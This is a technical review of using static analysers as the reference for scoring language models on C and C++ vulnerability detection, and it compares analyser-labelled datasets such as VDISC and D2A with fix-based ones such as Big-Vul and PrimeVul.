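# Static analysers as the reference for grading how well language models find vulnerabilities in C and C++

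## What a static analyser reports and how a detection score is computed from it

A static analyser is a program that examines source code without running it and reports suspected defects. Each report, called an alert, gives a location in the code and usually a type of defect. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) cites a count of 168,214 open-source projects, 77% of which used at least one analyser. Large language models are now used to find vulnerabilities too. To measure how well they do this, researchers need a reference, which is a set of answers treated as correct (many papers call it ground truth). Some evaluations use an analyser's output as that reference.

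The documentation of Infer, Meta's open-source analyser, includes a small C function that leaks memory. The function allocates memory for an integer, passes the pointer to a third-party function whose code Infer cannot see, and returns without freeing the memory. *Pulse*, the page on Infer's current memory checker, explains that the checker raises no alert because the unseen function might have freed the memory. If a language model flags the leak, an evaluation that uses Infer as its reference records a false alarm, just as it would if the model had made the leak up.

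The page also gives an example of the opposite case. A function whose code Infer cannot see sets a value to 5, and a later branch, which runs only if the value is not 5, dereferences a null pointer. Infer reports the dereference even though the program can never reach it. A model that correctly reports no bug in this code is scored as having missed one.

### How the main analysers read C and C++

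Static analysers tend to work in the same two steps, which *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes for three Java tools. The analyser first converts source code into an intermediate form, such as a syntax tree or a graph of the order in which statements can run. It then searches that form for violations of its rules, each of which targets one type of flaw. Tools for C and C++ differ mostly in how much of the program's behaviour the intermediate form keeps.

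Flawfinder scans a program's text for calls to functions with a history of security problems, such as `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking that the destination has room. It rates the risk of each call from the arguments. Its author, david.a.wheeler (2017), wrote in *Flawfinder* that by default the tool reports practically everything and sorts the results by expected risk, so most users start at the top. An evaluator who turns every alert into a label therefore gets a very different reference from one who keeps only the riskiest alerts.

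Semgrep matches patterns in the structure of the code. It can also track constants and trace untrusted input from where it enters the program to a dangerous call (taint analysis). The free edition analyses one function at a time, according to Semgrep's *Perform cross-file analysis*. The analysis considers every path through the code, including paths that can never run, and does little to track pointers. The company behind Semgrep tells users to expect both false positives and false negatives.

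CodeQL, from GitHub, turns the program into a relational database and runs queries over its syntax, control flow and data flow. A query for use after free looks for a pointer that one statement frees and a later statement uses. The tool can report only what the queries someone has written and enabled can find. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran seven analyser configurations on 20,000 C and C++ cases. The query list of their 2021 CodeQL release lacked the use-after-free query that the 2024 list contained.

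The Clang Static Analyzer explores paths by symbolic execution. It gives each unknown input a symbol, splits the path in two at every branch, and records which conditions hold on each side. If those conditions force a pointer to be null where the code dereferences it, the analyser raises an alert. The recorded conditions also let it discard many impossible paths, but the number of paths can double with each independent branch, so twenty in a row make more than a million. The tool keeps its running time reasonable partly by bounding the amount of checking, according to LLVM's *Clang Static Analyzer*, so it raises no alert for a bug beyond that bound.

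Cppcheck uses a lighter data-flow analysis and focuses on undefined behaviour and dangerous constructs. Its developers aim for as few false alarms as possible, and according to the Cppcheck manual, the tool misses some bugs it should find.

Infer is based on separation logic, which makes it possible to reason about one part of memory without considering the rest. It analyses each procedure separately and summarises what the procedure requires of memory on entry and how it leaves memory on exit. When one procedure calls another, Infer uses the callee's summary instead of its code. Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction* describes how the original checker worked out missing requirements. For example, if a procedure closes two resources in turn, the checker infers that both must be open at the start. Pulse has since replaced that checker, and it reports an error only when every condition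 on the faulty path holds for any input. If a function dereferences null only when its argument `n` is positive, Pulse does not report the defect unless the code contains a caller that passes a positive value, such as 1.

| Analyser | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder | Text patterns | Source files, no build |
| Semgrep | Structural patterns, some data flow | Source files, no build |
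| Cppcheck | Lightweight data flow | Source files; build settings help |
| CodeQL | Queries over a program database | A build it can observe, or build-free extraction |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Path exploration | Code that the Clang compiler can process |
| Infer | Separation logic, procedure summaries | A compilation it can capture |

The last column matters in evaluations because researchers often work with old snapshots or loose fragments that no longer compile. Infer translates files as the compiler compiles them, so it doesn't analyse files that the build skips. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), an evaluation of C and C++ code that language models wrote, CodeQL could analyse only the files that compiled. GitHub has since loosened this requirement. GitHub's *CodeQL scanning Rust and C/C++ without builds is now generally available* (2025) gives a success rate of over 70% without manual work, across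 more than 10,000 repositories in the preview. GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning for compiled languages* warns that scans without a build are less accurate where the tool guesses a project's dependencies wrongly or where the project generates code during its build.

An analysis can fail even when the code builds. Lipp and colleagues ran CodeQL on Binutils, a suite of programs for handling compiled code, for more than two weeks, with several retries, but got no output. They scored CodeQL as having found nothing there. The absence of an alert can therefore mean that the code has no flaw, that the analyser has no rule for the flaw, that the analysis hit a resource limit, or that it never reached the code. If an evaluation stores only the list of alerts, readers can't tell which of these happened.

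### Why every analyser makes errors

No analyser can catch every defect without ever raising a false alarm. If a null dereference is added after the last line of a program, it happens if and only if the original program finishes. An analyser that was right about every such program could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

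Analysers instead approximate a program's behaviour, raising false alarms when they consider behaviour that cannot occur and missing defects when they leave out behaviour that can. *ZeroFalse* (2025), which uses language models to filter analyser alerts, traces false alarms to impossible paths, developers' input checks that the tool fails to recognise, calls whose context the analysis ignores, and incomplete models of library functions. It also describes analysers as tending to report every potentially vulnerable path so that they overlook nothing. That description fits verification tools better than the analysers above. Semgrep offers no such guarantee, Cppcheck allows some misses to keep alerts few, and Pulse makes optimistic assumptions about code it cannot analyse. These tools produce both false alarms and misses. In the study by Lipp and colleagues, the best of six tools missed 47% of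 known vulnerabilities in real C programs, even under the most lenient scoring.

Pointers and macros create further difficulties in C and C++. Two pointers can hold the same address, so freeing memory through one leaves the other pointing at freed memory, and the analyser has to work out which pointers may share an address. Macros complicate analysis because the preprocessor replaces them with other text before the code is compiled. Semgrep parses the source before that replacement, so it doesn't need a build, but it has only the macro names to analyse, not the code they expand to.

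Build options determine which code is included in a program. The Cppcheck manual gives an example file with three divisions by zero, each under different preprocessor settings, and a line that stops compilation unless setting C is on. Cppcheck finds no bugs with only setting A on, one with A and C on, and all three when it tries the combinations itself. Lipp and colleagues had the same problem with real projects and dropped six vulnerabilities from their benchmark because they could not confirm that the vulnerable code was in the compiled program.

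A program that appears to run normally may still have undefined behaviour, such as writing past the end of an array. The C and C++ standards place no requirement on what the program does after such an error. It may crash, corrupt other data or continue normally, and the outcome may change with a different compiler.

### Weaknesses, bugs and vulnerabilities

An alert points to a possible bug, and many bugs never become vulnerabilities. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a system that attackers can exploit to compromise its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A vulnerability is one instance of a weakness, which is the underlying kind of defect.

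The memory leak in the Infer example is a bug whose weakness type is a failure to release memory. It becomes a vulnerability if an outsider can trigger it, perhaps by sending requests until a server runs out of memory. Calling it exploitable in the stricter sense requires showing that the attack works on the program as people build and run it. Hermann and colleagues surveyed 246 security analysers and found that the vulnerabilities these tools detect are rarely exploitable. A model graded against raw alerts is therefore being tested on a different task from finding security holes, even where every alert is correct.

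Two catalogues supply the labels. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness in a hierarchy. For example, CWE-416 is use after free and CWE-401 is failure to release memory. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each publicly recorded vulnerability in a specific product.

### From alerts to a score

Suppose an evaluation gives a model 2,000 functions, of which the reference marks half as vulnerable, and obtains these counts:

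| | Model flags the function | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: vulnerable | 800 true positives | 200 false negatives |
| Reference: safe | 100 false positives | 900 true negatives |

Recall is the share of vulnerable items that the model flags, 800 of 1,000, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, 100 of 1,000, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged items that are vulnerable, 800 of 900, or 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.84. Prevalence is the share of all items that are vulnerable, here 0.50.

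The reference's label determines a function's row in the confusion matrix, and the model's answer determines its column. If the reference is an analyser that misses a leak, a model that finds the leak gets a false positive, and a model that also misses it gets a true negative. Recall computed this way is only apparent recall, because true recall depends on which functions are actually vulnerable.

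Precision also depends heavily on prevalence. Write $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $\pi$ for prevalence:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The benchmark that Lipp and colleagues built from real programs has 55,203 functions, and known vulnerabilities affect 223 of them (0.4%). A model with the same recall of 0.80 and the same false-positive rate of 0.10 would flag about 178 of the vulnerable functions and about 5,498 of the others. Its precision would fall from 0.89 to 0.03 and its F1 from 0.84 to 0.06 because vulnerable functions are rarer in this benchmark. Lipp and colleagues reported the share of functions that each tool flagged instead of precision, because they had no verdict on the functions without known vulnerabilities, some of which may hold undiscovered ones.

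F1 can also be misleading on its own. If half the cases in a test set are vulnerable, a detector that flags every case has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Tang and colleagues, whose cases are half vulnerable and half fixed, therefore read F1 alongside the false-positive rate.

### What counts as one item

All these counts require a unit of grading, which may be a line, a function, a file or a whole project. Lines suit analysers badly, although they look the most exact. In the XML library Libxml2, the vulnerability CVE-2017-5130 begins with a possible integer overflow on the third line of a function. None of the six analysers that Lipp and colleagues ran flagged that line. Three flagged later lines, where the overflow could do damage, and a line-by-line comparison with the root cause would have scored all three as wrong. Lipp and colleagues therefore graded by function,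 after finding that cause and damage fell in the same function for about 92% of 111 vulnerabilities.

Analysers get credit for less precise alerts when detection is scored over larger units of code. Tang and colleagues count a vulnerable case as detected if the analyser raises at least one qualifying alert anywhere in the files that the security fix changed, and they warn that such a true positive does not mean the analyser found the labelled vulnerability. For example, CodeQL scored a perfect F1 for 2019 on HAProxy, a load balancer, although its alerts were in one file and the repair was in another. Scores for whole projects can be meaningless, because all nine codebases in the benchmark of Lipp and colleagues contain known vulnerabilities and a detector that flagged every codebase would make no errors.

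### Competitor, helper and judge

Research on language models uses static analysers in three roles, and their errors affect the results differently in each. One role is as a competitor, evaluated on the same test as the model. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested seven methods based on language models and four traditional tools on 265 known vulnerabilities in C/C++ and Java. If an analyser misses one of these vulnerabilities, only its own score falls.

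An analyser used as a helper supplies the model with evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists several systems that work this way. In LLift, a model examines an analyser's candidate bugs in the Linux kernel and discards those whose preconditions cannot hold. IRIS has the model write specifications that the analyser then uses to search a whole repository. An analyser's error can mislead the model in such systems, but an independent reference can still expose the mistake.

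When an analyser is used as a judge, its output determines what counts as correct. Researchers often use analysers this way on code that models write. *LLM-CSEC* did so with three tools and attributed the discrepancies between CodeQL and Snyk Code, a commercial analyser, to their different coverage and query sets. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used CodeQL for some weakness types and asked ChatGPT about others that static analysis has trouble detecting. The dispute over references concerns a different task, in which the model looks for vulnerabilities and its answers are graded against an analyser's alerts or a dataset that an analyser labelled. If the model reports a real vulnerability that the analyser missed, the report is scored as a false alarm. If the model correctly reports nothing where the analyser raised a false alert, that is scored as a miss. When the model is also given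 the same analyser's alerts as help, it can raise its score simply by repeating them.

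## The case for using analyser output as the reference

The best argument for analyser labels is scale. Nobody can read a million C functions by hand, and publicly recorded vulnerabilities cover only a small part of existing code, but an analyser can label all of that code unattended. In *D2A*, Zheng, Pujar and colleagues (2021) weighed the alternatives while building a dataset at IBM Research. Collections of confirmed vulnerabilities had good labels but perhaps too few examples to train a model. Synthetic programs were plentiful but followed a few fixed patterns and lacked the variety of real software. Labels from bug-fixing commits assumed that every function a fix changed had been faulty. Zheng and colleagues called static analysis, in some sense, the "most promising labeling approach".

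An alert from the analyser Infer gives the type of defect and the steps that lead to it, whereas a commit shows only which lines a developer changed. An evaluation can use these details to check whether a model found the right flaw, as well as whether it picked the right function.

Analyser labels are also easy to reproduce. Two research groups that run the same version of a deterministic tool with the same rules get the same alerts, so they can compare their scores. If the rules are public, anyone can read the rule behind a label that looks wrong. A human reviewer's judgement is harder to inspect, and a second reviewer may disagree with it.

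People can use these labels without believing that all of them are correct. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, use CodeQL to compare ways of making models write safer code, and base their conclusions on relative trends across methods. If the tool makes the same mistakes for every model, the ranking can be right even though each score is wrong. The argument fails when the mistakes lower some models' scores more than others'. In a detection test, for example, a model that finds many bugs outside the analyser's rules loses more points than a model that finds few.

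### How Draper labelled a million functions

Researchers had already trained a classifier on analyser labels for Java code, but only on a single repository. VDISC, a dataset from the American research organisation Draper, applied the idea to C and C++ on a far larger scale. In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, Russell, Kim and colleagues (2018) collected more than 12 million functions from the Debian Linux distribution and public GitHub repositories to have enough examples to train neural networks. Many were copies of one another, and copies that land in both the training and the test data inflate a model's score, so the team dropped any function that matched another in its simplified source text or in the features they extracted by compiling it. That left 1,274,366 unlabelled functions.

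Running the code with a wide range of inputs can expose subtle flaws, but it was too slow. Testing about 400 functions from one module of LibTIFF, an image library, took nearly a day. At that rate, the full set would have taken more than eight years.

Commit messages were also a poor basis for labelling functions. Both people and machine-learning models did badly at predicting from a message whether a change had broken or repaired the project's build. Searching for words such as "buggy" and "fixed" gave more relevant results, but left far fewer functions to label and still needed a lot of manual inspection.

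Russell and colleagues chose the open-source analysers Clang, Cppcheck and Flawfinder. Many of these tools' alerts concern style or tidiness, so a team of security researchers matched each type of alert to a CWE and decided whether that weakness was likely to make code vulnerable. The team matched Clang's alert for an out-of-bounds array access to CWE-805, buffer access with an incorrect length value, and labelled any function with that alert "vulnerable". They matched Cppcheck's alert for an unused member of a data structure to CWE-563, which they regarded as poor practice but not a security risk, so they labelled functions with only that alert "not vulnerable".

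The three tools produced 390 types of alert, and the team judged 149 of them relevant to security. Roughly 6.8% of functions had at least one such alert according to the paper, although its table of counts gives 82,411 functions, or 6.5%. Classic buffer overflows made up 38.2% of the weaknesses and other memory-bounds errors 18.9%.

This method takes little human work because people made 390 decisions, one for each type of alert, and software did the rest. This also means that nobody checked whether a given alert was correct for a given function. Removing irrelevant types of alert does not remove false alarms of relevant types or find flaws that all three tools miss.

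### The labellers' own scores on Juliet

The same paper has evidence about how often such errors occur. Besides the open-source code, Russell and colleagues used the Juliet test suite from SATE IV, an evaluation of analysers run by the US standards agency NIST. Juliet consists of synthetic programs with planted flaws, so the right answers are known. They scored both the three labellers and their own models on it. The table gives F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

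| | F1 on Juliet | MCC on Juliet | F1 on Debian and GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang | 0.450 | 0.227 | – |
| Flawfinder | 0.365 | 0.079 | – |
| Cppcheck | 0.050 | 0.060 | – |
| Word counts with a random forest | 0.786 | 0.607 | 0.498 |
| Convolutional network | 0.840 | 0.698 | 0.540 |
| Convolutional network with a random forest | 0.824 | 0.672 | 0.566 |

About 43% of the functions in the Juliet test data are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have an F1 of 0.60. All three labellers scored below that. Judging by its MCC, Clang's alerts carried some information, but Flawfinder's and Cppcheck's were close to guesswork.

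These figures don't give the error rate of the VDISC labels. The paper scores the tools one at a time, whereas the dataset combines them, and a combination catches at least as many flaws as its best member. Juliet's short artificial programs also differ from Debian's code. Still, the tools that scored poorly on code with known flaws were the only source of labels for the code whose flaws were unknown.

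The models' apparent advantage over the analysers that labelled their training data is misleading, because Russell and colleagues also trained them on Juliet functions with their true labels. The models' high scores on Juliet therefore show that they learned from correct answers, not that a model trained only on analyser labels can avoid the analysers' mistakes.

For Debian and GitHub code, the reference was the analysers' output, so an F1 of 0.566 measures how well the model predicts which functions the tools will flag. Much of the drop from 0.824 on Juliet reflects prevalence, since only 6.5% of the Debian and GitHub functions are labelled vulnerable. AUROC, the chance that a random vulnerable function scores higher than a random safe one, does not depend on prevalence. For the same model, it was 0.936 on Juliet and 0.904 on the open-source code. Russell and colleagues attribute the models'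 better results on Juliet to its consistent style and its many examples of each flaw.

The simplest model counts the words in a function and ignores their order, so it cannot distinguish a length check before a copy from one after it. Its AUROC on the open-source code was still 0.883, almost as high as the best model's. It relied on signs of a function's length and complexity, and on calls that programmers often misuse, such as `memcpy` and `malloc`. Flawfinder also looks for risky calls, so a model can probably predict many of Flawfinder's alerts without determining whether the call is safe.

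Russell and colleagues end their paper by recommending that future work use better labels, taken from running the code or from security patches. They write that a model's scores would then complement static analysis more.

### D2A: keeping the alerts that a fix removes

D2A tries to correct an analyser's false alarms with evidence from a project's history. Zheng and colleagues had seen how serious the problem was when developers reviewed 166 potentially security-related Infer alerts on OpenSSL, the encryption library, and confirmed only 13. They reasoned that if an alert disappears after a bug fix, it probably pointed to the bug. They applied this idea to six C projects, including OpenSSL and the video library FFmpeg, in five steps:

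1. A program read commit messages and selected 14,447 commits that looked like bug fixes.
2. Infer analysed the code just before and just after each commit. It succeeded on both versions for 11,846 commits.
3. The team compared the two lists of alerts. An alert that appeared only in the earlier version became a candidate for a real bug.
4. They merged repeated alerts after removing file names and line numbers, because the same code often moves within a project.
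5. They rejected a candidate if the same alert came back in a later version, or if the commit had not changed any code on the path that Infer described.

Infer raised 349,373,753 alerts on the earlier versions, which merging reduced to 1,295,623. Of these, 18,653 (1.4%) passed every test and were labelled positive. The other 1,276,970 were labelled negative. The team also added the repaired version of each positive example as a negative, which gives a model closely matched code to tell apart.

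The filter can remove an alert that appears and disappears without a clear cause, or one that vanishes after a change elsewhere. It also adds a second source of evidence, since a developer changed the flagged code and described the change in words that suggested a fix. That makes a D2A positive more credible than a raw Infer alert.

D2A can only sort alerts that Infer has raised, so a commit that fixes a flaw Infer never reported adds no positive example. The negative labels are doubtful because a real bug that nobody fixed in the selected commits is labelled the same way as a false alarm. Some positive labels are also wrong, because an alert can disappear when a developer rewrites a function in a way that Infer handles differently. When reviewers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only 17 of 41 positive labels.

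D2A also weakens two of the general arguments for analysers, that they are repeatable and that they are cheap. Infer does not always give the same answer on the same code, especially when it runs several tasks in parallel. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each analysis in a single thread, which took about 12 hours for one pair of FFmpeg versions. Analysing all 4,930 FFmpeg pairs one after another would have taken nearly seven years, so the team spread the work across a computing cluster. This is still cheaper than having experts review a million alerts, but the computing cost is substantial.

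### Snyk VulnBench: models graded directly against a tool

VDISC and D2A turn analyser alerts into datasets. The most explicit recent example of grading models directly against a tool's findings is *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Snyk, 2026), in which Snyk used Snyk Code, an analyser it sells, as the reference for small web applications. The benchmark covers JavaScript, so its scores don't carry over to C and C++, but the grading problem is the same.

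The reference contains 44 findings in 10 projects. Snyk gave five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models the same instructions and ran each configuration five times on every project. The scoring was lenient, in that a model got credit for naming the same type of vulnerability as the reference even if it gave a different file or line. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort had the best F1, 75.4%, with a recall of 68.0% and a precision of 91.5%. Snyk Code necessarily scored 100%, since it was reproducing its own findings.

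In one project, all 25 model runs wrongly reported SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, while Snyk Code correctly raised no alert. A function called `dbQuery` receives a query built from user input, but it only prints the text and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack.

In another project, the code appends an identifier to a `DELETE` command and sends the result to a real database. Again, all 25 runs reported an injection and the reference contained none. This time, Snyk thinks the models are probably right and describes the omission as a likely gap in its product. The benchmark counted both reports the same way, as findings outside the reference.

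Snyk acknowledges that its F1 score "should not be read as true vulnerability-detection accuracy", because it measures agreement with Snyk Code. The company also says the reference would be circular if treated as universal truth, and it plans to add a separate track with independent answers.

The benchmark does support the argument about repeatability. Snyk Code gave identical results on all five runs. Of the 161 model findings outside the reference, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs, while 134 of the 158 findings that matched the reference appeared in every run. But consistent results may still be wrong. The models reported the harmless `dbQuery` call just as consistently as the likely real injection, and Snyk Code would omit that injection on every run until someone changed its rules.

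### Queries chosen for one weakness

Analysers make a better reference when the task is narrow. Sun and colleagues asked models to complete short pieces of Python, C and C++ code, each designed to elicit a particular weakness. They discarded completions that did not compile and ran CodeQL queries specific to that weakness on the rest. The analyser only had to look for one known type of flaw in a small, complete program, instead of searching a large project for anything dangerous.

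The team used 41 CodeQL queries, 29 of them official and 12 written for particular scenarios in earlier benchmarks. The original benchmark's creators had inspected the queries by hand and reported one false positive and one false negative to CodeQL's developers, who fixed both. Sun and colleagues then inspected 40 outputs, some that CodeQL had flagged and some that it had not. CodeQL's results differed from theirs on three, giving it a precision of 95.0% and a recall of 90.5%.

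Two C programs illustrate the disagreements. In the false positive, a program writes a random number between 0 and 1 into a buffer of 100 characters. CodeQL reported a possible overflow, although the formatted number needs only a few characters. In the false negative, a program requests memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded. The query missed that the program would dereference a null pointer if the request failed.

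Three disagreements in 40 is a good result, but the sample is small. A true disagreement rate anywhere between about 2% and 20% could plausibly produce it. The recall is also higher than it would be in normal use, because the sample contained as many flagged outputs as unflagged ones. About 70% of the original models' outputs passed CodeQL's checks. If the sample's error rates held for 100 such outputs, about 28 of the 30 flagged ones and 7 of the 70 unflagged ones would be vulnerable, and CodeQL's recall would be about 80%.

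Analysers did much worse on a similar task in a larger audit. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers examine 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote, each for one target weakness. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep found 54%. About a third of the programs that CodeQL flagged, and nearly half of those that Semgrep flagged, did not have the weakness. Sun and colleagues' tailored queries may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also covered different programs and weaknesses. Each set of queries needs its own check, because a narrow task alone does not make an analyser reliable.

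In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), a human expert checked a sample of alerts from a broader scan of generated projects and confirmed 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's. The expert reviewed only code that the tools had flagged, so these figures don't measure how many vulnerabilities the tools missed.

### How common the practice is

Researchers routinely use analysers to evaluate code that models write. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed papers from leading software-engineering journals and conferences in 2025, and eight of the nine studies of code generation used analysers this way, although some were more concerned with general quality than with security. Four of the eight included no manual inspection. Seven covered Python and none listed C or C++ by name, so *LLM-CSEC*'s method is more typical than its choice of C and C++. *WildCode Revisited*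 (2025) reviewed earlier security checks of generated code and likewise found that most relied mainly on static analysis.

Firouzi and Ghafari list 24 studies that use models for vulnerability detection and related tasks such as repair. None of them used VDISC or D2A. Most used collections built from security fixes, such as Big-Vul and Devign. The studies used analysis tools mainly as aids.

A wider survey of 227 studies, *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), gives a similar picture. Devign was used for training or testing in 53 studies and Big-Vul in 50, while D2A was used in 10 and VDISC in 8. At most 18 studies, less than 8% of the total, therefore used D2A or VDISC. VDISC is the largest of the 22 datasets in *Vulnerability Detection*, an overview by Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025), but its size has not made up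 for doubts about its labels. The overview marks it as less reliable because analysers labelled it.

Few detection studies grade a model against an analyser's alerts, and the clearest recent example, from Snyk, is in JavaScript. Recent studies more often test analysers alongside the models. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compared three analysers with three language models. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of software for autonomous vehicles, scored analysers and language models against 46 flawed locations that developers had since repaired.

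Some new work on C and C++ comes close to direct grading. In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) train small models to explain security flaws, using Semgrep as an "oracle" for 670 of their 1,993 functions. Their prompts give the model the verdict and the evidence in advance, so the test measures how well it explains a finding rather than whether it can detect one. They also warn that agreement with Semgrep on the 670 functions is not independent evidence, because the same rules produced the labels.

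In September 2026, the *LLMVul* dataset revived the VDISC approach for code written with AI assistants. Farhad and Dass (2026) collected 21,430 C and C++ functions from GitHub and offer them for testing vulnerability detectors, among other uses. They check every function with Semgrep, Flawfinder and a set of 54 text patterns. A function counts as vulnerable if at least two of the three flag it, and as safe if none does. This rule labelled 1,540 functions vulnerable and 17,211 safe. Only one of the three flagged the remaining 2,679, which Farhad and Dass leave out of the labelled set.

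Requiring two votes should remove some false alarms. If one vote were enough, as in VDISC, 4,219 functions would count as vulnerable instead of 1,540. But the votes are not independent. Flawfinder and the text patterns both search for dangerous function calls, as do some of the Semgrep rules, so a single harmless `strcpy` can get two or more votes.

Farhad and Dass also inspected 100 functions by hand and report a kappa of 0.79, which indicates substantial agreement between the two reviewers after correcting for chance. This kappa does not measure how often the reviewers agreed with the tools. All 100 functions came from the group that the vote had labelled vulnerable, so the inspection could not find vulnerabilities among the 17,211 functions labelled safe.

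## The case for references that do not depend on an analyser

Russell and colleagues recommended that later datasets take their labels from security patches or from running the code. The argument is that a reference must be more accurate than the models it grades and must make different mistakes. If an analyser flags harmless calls to `strcpy` and a model does too, the model gains marks for every false alarm they share.

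Analysers may be poor references for two reasons. Even the best one that Lipp and colleagues ran missed nearly half of the known vulnerabilities, and some tools search for the same risky function names that models rely on. However, references that do not depend on an analyser also contain errors, and some cost far more.

### Labels from security fixes

Most researchers who avoid analysers take their labels from flaws that developers have already found and fixed. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a script collects commits that fixed known vulnerabilities, for example from links in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The script labels the old version of every function that a commit changed as vulnerable. It labels the new version as safe, along with the functions that the commit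 left alone. Big-Vul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul all use this method. For Devign, researchers searched commit messages for security-related words and then checked the selected commits by hand.

The method takes little effort, but it assumes that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions. Some of the commits don't fix a vulnerability at all, and others include unrelated edits, such as tidying the spacing or replacing a constant with a named macro. A fix can also require changes to functions that aren't vulnerable. If a developer stops a buffer overflow by adding a size parameter to a function, every caller has to pass the new argument, and the script labels all the callers vulnerable. Other flaws, such as race conditions, may arise from several functions together, so no single function is the vulnerable one.

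Three teams have checked these labels by hand. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) examined 70 functions from each of four datasets. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) examined 100 from each of three, which took more than 150 hours. Ding and colleagues sampled 50 per dataset. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that the reviewers considered correct.

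| Dataset | Source of the labels | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Fixes, with commits checked by hand | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| Big-Vul | Fixes linked to CVEs | 54% | 39% | – |
| DiverseVul | Fixes from security trackers | – | 65% | – |
| SVEN | Fixes, with functions checked by hand | – | – | 94% |
| D2A | Infer alerts that a fix removed | 29% | – | – |
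| Juliet | Synthetic programs | 100% | – | – |

The gap between 80% and 47% for Devign is too wide to be chance in samples of this size. The teams applied different standards. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines related to the reported flaw and counted doubtful cases as correct, including some functions that merely called vulnerable code. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that was the source of the flaw. They also suggest that the earlier figure is higher because it includes safe functions, but Croft and colleagues sampled only functions labelled vulnerable. Ding and colleagues found that many of Devign's commits had not fixed a security flaw, despite the manual check.

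The audit by Croft and colleagues is the most useful for comparing analyser labels with the alternatives, because the same reviewers judged both. D2A did worst by far, with 20 of 70 labels correct. Most of its alerts were false, and most of the commits its creators' program selected were not vulnerability fixes. Over 97% of the alerts belonged to the analyser's least reliable class. However, D2A was the only dataset with analyser labels in the audit, and none of the three teams checked VDISC.

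Choosing commits more carefully removes only some of the errors. Among the wrong labels that Risse and colleagues found, commits mistaken for vulnerability fixes accounted for 54% in Devign but 3% in DiverseVul. In DiverseVul, 66% of the wrong labels came from functions that were not vulnerable but had to be changed to accommodate a fix elsewhere. SVEN's 94% label accuracy suggests that checking every function by hand works much better, but SVEN has only 417 vulnerable functions in C and C++.

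Merging datasets doesn't help either. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, checked 68 test functions from a combination of Big-Vul and CVEfixes after removing duplicates. Only 30 had a correct label, which in this audit includes the right CWE, and only 21 of those also had all the code a reader would need to confirm the flaw and its repair.

### Missing context and doubtful "safe" labels

Even when a label is correct, the function alone may not contain enough information to infer it. In all 151 functions that Risse and colleagues confirmed as vulnerable, the vulnerability depended on something outside the function. One function, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, divides by an argument called `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero, but nothing in the function shows whether a caller can pass zero. A model given only this function has to guess. In 88% of the 81 detection papers that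 Risse and colleagues surveyed, models had to judge functions in isolation like this.

Models can guess well from clues that have little to do with security. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone. On Big-Vul it had an F1 of 0.86, against 0.96 for the best published model. On DiverseVul it scored 0.11 against 0.48, so the clues vary in strength. The Devign scores, 0.62 and 0.68, are also close, but neither is impressive, because about 48% of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable and a detector that flagged all of them would have an F1 of 0.65.

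The safe labels are even less certain, and none of the three audits measured their accuracy. In Big-Vul, "safe" means only that a fix changed the function's file but not the function. Croft and colleagues found identical functions labelled both safe and vulnerable, because a flaw unknown at the time of one fix was discovered later. In an earlier dataset, their team had found at least twice as many latent (not yet reported) vulnerabilities as known ones.

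Risse and colleagues also examined 90 functions labelled safe, and for 82 of them could construct a context in which the function would be vulnerable. Those labels may still be right, since the functions may be harmless in their original programs. But a fix-based reference, like an analyser, penalises a model for finding a real flaw that the reference does not include.

### Scoring vulnerable and fixed code in pairs

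Ding and colleagues tried to correct several of these problems in PrimeVul. They merged four earlier datasets built from fixes, removed duplicates and discarded most of the doubtful functions. They kept a function if it was the only one the fix changed, and reviewers agreed with 86% of these labels in a sample of 50. They also kept a function if the NVD's description named it, or if the description named the function's file and the fix changed no other function in that file. Reviewers agreed with 92% of these labels. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones.

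The PrimeVul dataset includes 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. The model classifies each version separately and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the repaired one. Ding and colleagues also count how often it flags both, flags neither or gets them the wrong way round.

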